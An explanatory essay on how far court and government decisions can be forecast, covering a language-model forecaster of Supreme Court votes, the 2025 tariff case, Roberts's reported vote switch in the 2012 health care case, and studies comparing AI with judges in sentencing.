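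This method wouldn't work at the Supreme Court, where normally all nine justices hear every case. A court with a fixed membership can instead hide who wrote or supported an opinion, which gives a model less to learn about any one judge. The Supreme Court already issues many unsigned orders in emergency cases, often with little explanation. Stiglitz doesn't recommend unexplained decisions as a way to limit forecasting, because judges are supposed to give reasons, but he notes that an unsigned opinion can still include a full explanation.

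Some courts don't publish dissents. The Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single unsigned opinion, and France's highest administrative court does not allow dissents. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did not publish them until 1971. A model like Stiglitz's learns from each judge's recorded votes, so nobody could train one on such a court. A model could still predict the result from the court's past rulings, but not which judges were likely to be in doubt.

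## What happens when the outcome depends on one person's discretion?

When judges have voted in secret, forecasters can reduce their uncertainty by learning more, because the votes already exist. But when a judge hasn't decided yet, no leak, transcript or better model can reveal the decision, so learning more doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

Stiglitz uses a weighted coin to distinguish the chance of heads from the forecaster's confidence in that estimate. A model might give a justice a 99 percent chance of voting to reverse while also treating 1 percent as a reasonable estimate, which would make the forecast of little use to a client. More evidence can show how the coin is weighted, but not how the next toss will land.

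Justices have reasons for their votes, and a vote may look random only because outsiders can't see those reasons. But some justices are still undecided when their private conference begins, and until they decide, even they don't know how they will vote.

### The most that anyone can get right

Suppose that eight of the nine votes in a case are certain and split four to four. The ninth justice has a 60 percent chance of voting to reverse. The best strategy is to predict reversal every time such a case comes up, which will be right 60 percent of the time. A forecaster who tried to be clever by predicting reversal in six cases out of ten and affirmance in the other four would do worse, because

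0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent.

Suppose eight justices are certain to split evenly and the ninth has a 60 percent chance of voting for one side. A forecaster who correctly gives that side a 60 percent chance of winning would have an average Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. This limit applies equally to a language model, a crowd, a law professor and the other eight justices. The same forecaster would get 8.6 of the nine votes right on average, or 96 percent, despite knowing little about who will win.

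The highest accuracy possible over a whole term depends on how many of its cases are like this. If 14 of 56 cases were 60–40 and the rest were certain, the best possible forecaster would average 90 percent. Nobody can observe how many such cases there are, and a forecaster's doubts are a poor guide to the number. If the Experience Model's reversal probabilities for OT2024 had been the true odds, a forecaster who always picked the likelier side would have expected to get about 38 of the 56 cases right.

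The model got 46 right, more than its probabilities implied. If the cases were independent, luck would produce a surplus that large only about one time in a hundred. Some of the uncertainty in its forecasts therefore probably came from the model's limitations, and the highest achievable accuracy for that term was probably well above the 68 percent its probabilities imply.

### When votes move together

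The outcome can turn on one consideration that sways several justices, as well as on one justice. In an invented version of the tariff case, the three liberals are certain to vote against the president, so the government needs five of the six conservatives. If each of the six independently has a 70 percent chance of siding with the government, its chance of winning is

6 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3 + 0.7⁶ = 42 percent.

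If the government's lawyer makes a damaging concession at the argument, each of the six conservatives' chance of siding with the government might fall ten points, to 60 percent. The government's chance of winning would then nearly halve, to 23 percent. That drop is about the size of the one on Kalshi after the real argument.

The odds also change if forecasters don't know which way the shared factor will go. Suppose there is an even chance that the conservatives will all see the case as being about emergencies or all see it as being about taxes. Each has a 90 percent chance of backing the president in the first situation and a 50 percent chance in the second, so each justice's overall chance is still 70 percent. But the government wins 89 percent of the time in the first situation and 11 percent in the second, for an average of 50 percent.

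A forecaster who had every justice's probability exactly right but treated the votes as independent would expect the government to lose a case it had an even chance of winning. The forecaster would also put the chance that all six conservatives vote together at 12 percent instead of 27.

The shared shock in Stiglitz's simulation is a poor fit for justices who tend to diverge. Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh went to the same high school, clerked for the same justice in the same term and were appointed by the same president. In 2025 they were on the same side in only half of the closely divided cases, according to Isgur, and Kavanaugh agreed with Gorsuch less often than with any other colleague except Justice Jackson.

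### Two conservatives and a tariff

The tariff ruling depended on how those two justices and Chief Justice Roberts voted. Two days after the argument, *The most conservative Supreme Court justices will likely join the liberals* (Ma, 2025) reported a forecast by James Lucier, an analyst at the research firm Capital Alpha Partners. Lucier thought that Justice Barrett would probably join the three liberals against the president, and that Justices Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch seemed to belong with them. He considered Roberts and Kavanaugh the most likely to uphold the tariffs, though he had doubts about them too. His forecast pointed to a 7–2 defeat for Trump.

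Trump lost 6–3, with Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissenting. Lucier's main forecast picked the right winner but got only six of the nine votes right. He had also described a minimum case, in which Barrett and Gorsuch joined the liberals for a 5–4 ruling, and it was wrong only about Roberts's vote.

Lucier reasonably expected the three most conservative justices to object to a president taking over powers that belong to Congress. Gorsuch had hinted at this objection during the argument, when he worried about a "one-way ratchet" that would move power permanently to the White House. Lucier was right about Gorsuch but wrong about Thomas and Alito, so knowing a justice's philosophy was not enough to predict how he would apply it.

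A simple left-to-right ranking of the justices would have failed differently. Under that ranking, a 6–3 defeat for the president would require Gorsuch to dissent with Thomas and Alito, and Kavanaugh to join the majority. But Kavanaugh wrote the main dissent, which relied on the law's text, historical practice and the Court's precedents, as Bomboy reports. Isgur notes that he has been in the majority more often than any other justice since at least 1953.

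The legality of the tariffs was also in real doubt. The appeals court that ruled against them was divided, with four judges concluding that the emergency law allowed the tariffs and four others that it allowed no tariffs at all, according to the Supreme Court's opinion. Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar writing for SCOTUSblog, sees significant differences among the six conservative justices in this case, though he finds it tempting to treat them as a bloc.

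### The vote that Roberts changed

A justice can also reconsider a vote. In June 2012 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold the individual mandate, the part of President Obama's health care law that required Americans to buy insurance or pay a penalty. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion with the support of the four liberals.

Within days, Jan Crawford of CBS reported that Roberts had first voted to strike the mandate down. Two people who knew about the deliberations told her that he had sided with the conservatives after the argument in March and assigned himself the opinion. Over the next six weeks, as he worked on it, newspapers and politicians warned that such a ruling would damage the Court. The other conservatives noticed him becoming "wobbly". Justice Kennedy led a month-long effort to win him back, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's account of the CBS report.

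Nobody outside the Court knows why Roberts changed his mind. At least one conservative justice asked him and found the answer unsatisfactory. CBS News' *Roberts not willing to go as far as conservatives on health law* reports that even when he was ready to strike down the mandate, he, unlike the other conservatives, did not want to strike down the whole law.

Roberts reportedly also changed his vote on the part of the law that expanded Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. States that refused the expansion would have lost the program entirely. The Hill's *Book offers new details of Chief Justice Roberts's negotiation with liberal justices* summarizes a 2019 biography by the journalist Joan Biskupic, who wrote that Roberts at first joined the four liberals in upholding the expansion. He then negotiated with Justices Breyer and Kagan, and the Court made the expansion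 optional by a vote of 7–2, according to the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Healthcare*. If so, three of the five votes to uphold the expansion changed together because the justices were bargaining with one another.

These accounts come from people with an interest in how the story is told, though Crawford and Biskupic agree about Roberts's first vote on the mandate. If they are right, Roberts switched after the conference, and a clerk who leaked the first votes would have misled a forecaster on both questions. The conference vote is still the best evidence anyone could have, since justices rarely switch, but Roberts remained free to change his vote.

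An outsider could have read the same warnings in the press that May, and Crawford reported that Roberts pays attention to coverage of the Court. That might have justified raising the mandate's chances a little, but the outsider could not have known from it how Roberts would respond to the pressure.

### Does low accuracy reveal discretion?

Stiglitz thinks forecasting models could show where judges have the most discretion. He starts from the idea that law should guide people's conduct, which it can do only if they can foresee how courts will apply it. A model trained on past decisions learns whatever patterns they contain, so in an area where it often fails, there may be few patterns to learn, and outcomes may depend on the judges' discretion. H. L. A. Hart called this the "open texture" of law, where the rules don't settle the case.

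The Experience Model's results for OT2024 seem to fit. It got all eight civil rights cases right but only six of the ten criminal procedure cases. The table covers the areas with at least three cases. Its last column uses Stiglitz's detailed scores to show how a rule that always predicts reversal would have done, though his scores don't give an exact number for civil rights and due process.

| Area of law | Cases | Model right | Always "reverse" right |
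|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal procedure | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Economic activity | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| First Amendment | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Judicial power | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Civil rights | 8 | 8 | 6 to 8 |
| Due process | 3 | 3 | 1 to 3 |

Much of the difference in accuracy between areas comes from how often the Court reversed. The justices affirmed four of the ten criminal procedure cases but at most two of the eight civil rights cases. In economic cases the model predicted reversal all 16 times, so its 75 percent accuracy there is just the reversal rate. An area can look predictable, even if its law is unclear, because the justices mostly took cases they meant to reverse.

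The small number of cases is an even simpler explanation. The model made ten errors in the whole term. If it were equally accurate in every area, a random set of ten cases would include four or more of those errors about one time in fifteen. The chance is higher for the worst of six areas, picked after seeing the results. On individual votes, where there is more data, the gap between civil rights and criminal procedure narrows to 75 percent versus 69 percent.

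One of the two other explanations Stiglitz discusses is that the model may have learned less about some areas of law, just as general-purpose models write better code in popular programming languages than in obscure ones. He thinks this is unlikely because large models are trained on text about every area, and he suggests checking the model's calibration in each area once there are enough cases.

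The other explanation is that criminal defendants pursue cases they are unlikely to win, so their cases raise even small ambiguities in the law. The model's average probability of reversal was lowest in criminal procedure, at 54 percent, compared with 69 percent in economic cases. Stiglitz replies that people facing prison need predictable law more than most. That is a good reason to worry about unpredictable criminal law, but it does not show that judicial discretion causes the unpredictability.

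His own test of oral argument transcripts counts against the discretion account, because part of what looked like discretion was information the model lacked. The model did much worse on votes in criminal procedure and First Amendment cases than in other areas until it was given the transcripts, when it did about as well as elsewhere.

Forecasts can be highly accurate even when the decision-maker has discretion. A judge who was free to choose and always sided with landlords would be perfectly predictable. The ideological splits that seem to make June's cases easy to forecast come from the people on the bench as much as from the rules.

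### One judge, one sentence

Criminal sentencing depends more on one person than a Supreme Court vote does, because a single judge usually chooses the sentence. Judges given the same facts often choose very different sentences, which researchers call sentencing disparity. In a 1974 American study, fifty federal judges read identical files, and their sentences for one extortionist ranged from three to twenty years.

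Language models vary much less. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a University of Haifa study accepted by *Justice Quarterly*, compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges. The judges and the models sentenced the defendants in the same two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and the researchers tried several kinds of prompt. The models' sentences were more consistent than the judges', and every model deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did.

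The researchers used the judges' average sentence as their benchmark because nobody knows the correct sentence. They conclude that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges. But the average is the wrong target for a forecaster, because a defendant appears before one judge.

Suppose five judges would give the same defendant 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6, and on average they are 2.4 years away from it. A model that says 7 is only one year away, so it beats the judges by the study's measure. But if the court assigns one of the five at random, the model's forecast will miss that judge's sentence by 2.6 years on average. Squared errors show where the miss comes from:

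average squared error = spread among the judges + (model − average)² = 8 + 1 = 9.

The spread here is the judges' average squared distance from their own mean. A model that predicted that mean exactly would remove only the 1 that comes from missing it. The spread of 8 would remain until the forecaster learned which judge has the case and how that judge tends to sentence. Almost any sensible number near the middle will look better than a typical judge by the study's measure, because judges at the extremes raise the average human error.

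A sentence close to the average isn't necessarily fairer, either. If the right sentence for this defendant were 10 years, a model's answer of 5 years would be off by 5, while the judges would be off by 4 on average.

The second Haifa study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), compared the models' sentences with those that courts had actually imposed and found a strong correlation. Correlation measures whether the models give longer sentences when the courts do, and a model can do that by ranking rape as more serious than a minor assault. A model that doubled every real sentence would correlate perfectly with the courts but get every sentence wrong.

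To forecast a particular judge's sentence, a model needs that judge's past sentences in comparable cases. The Experience Model similarly relies on the justices' past votes, which are public and can be compared because the justices decide the same cases. Trial judges seldom sentence the same defendant, so a forecaster has to work out whether a judge is severe or has just been assigned more serious crimes.

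### Agency heads and presidents

The head of an agency usually starts from a staff recommendation. If an agency's past directors followed it 95 percent of the time, a forecaster who always repeated the recommendation would have been right 95 percent of the time. But the forecaster would have missed all the decisions people most want to forecast, the ones in which the director overruled the experts, as the FDA did with its outside advisers on aducanumab.

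It is hard to estimate how often a new director will overrule the staff. If the director overrules them in two of the first five decisions, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of overruling them on the next decision at (2 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 43 percent. But a director who overruled the staff only 10 percent of the time would still do so at least twice in the first five decisions about 8 percent of the time. After fifty decisions, a forecaster would know the rate fairly well, but might still not know which recommendation the director would reject next.

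A president can act without any formal recommendation. In April 2025, less than a week after imposing the "reciprocal" tariffs, Trump raised the rate on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent, and the next day he raised it to 125 percent. The Supreme Court's opinion lists these changes among many others, including later exemptions for beef, coffee and fruit. A model with every trade statistic and speech might have expected the rate to rise, but it would have had little basis for choosing between 84 and 125 percent. An aide who knew about the 84 percent rate in advance would have had a forecast that was accurate for only one day.

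The direction of a president's choice is sometimes much easier to forecast than the details. In the week of the tariff argument, Christopher Hodge, an economist at the bank Natixis, predicted that losing in court would set the administration back only temporarily because it could use other laws, Ma reported. On the day of the ruling, Trump promised a 10 percent global tariff under a different law, according to PBS.

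The other tariff laws are slower and harder to use, which helps forecasters. The administration had claimed that the emergency law let the president tax any product from any country at any rate, and change the rate overnight. When a law requires an investigation, the process produces notices, reports and dates that a model can read before the president decides. In a crisis driven by one leader, such as South Korea's in 2024, the leader may skip such steps, so that the first public document is the decision.
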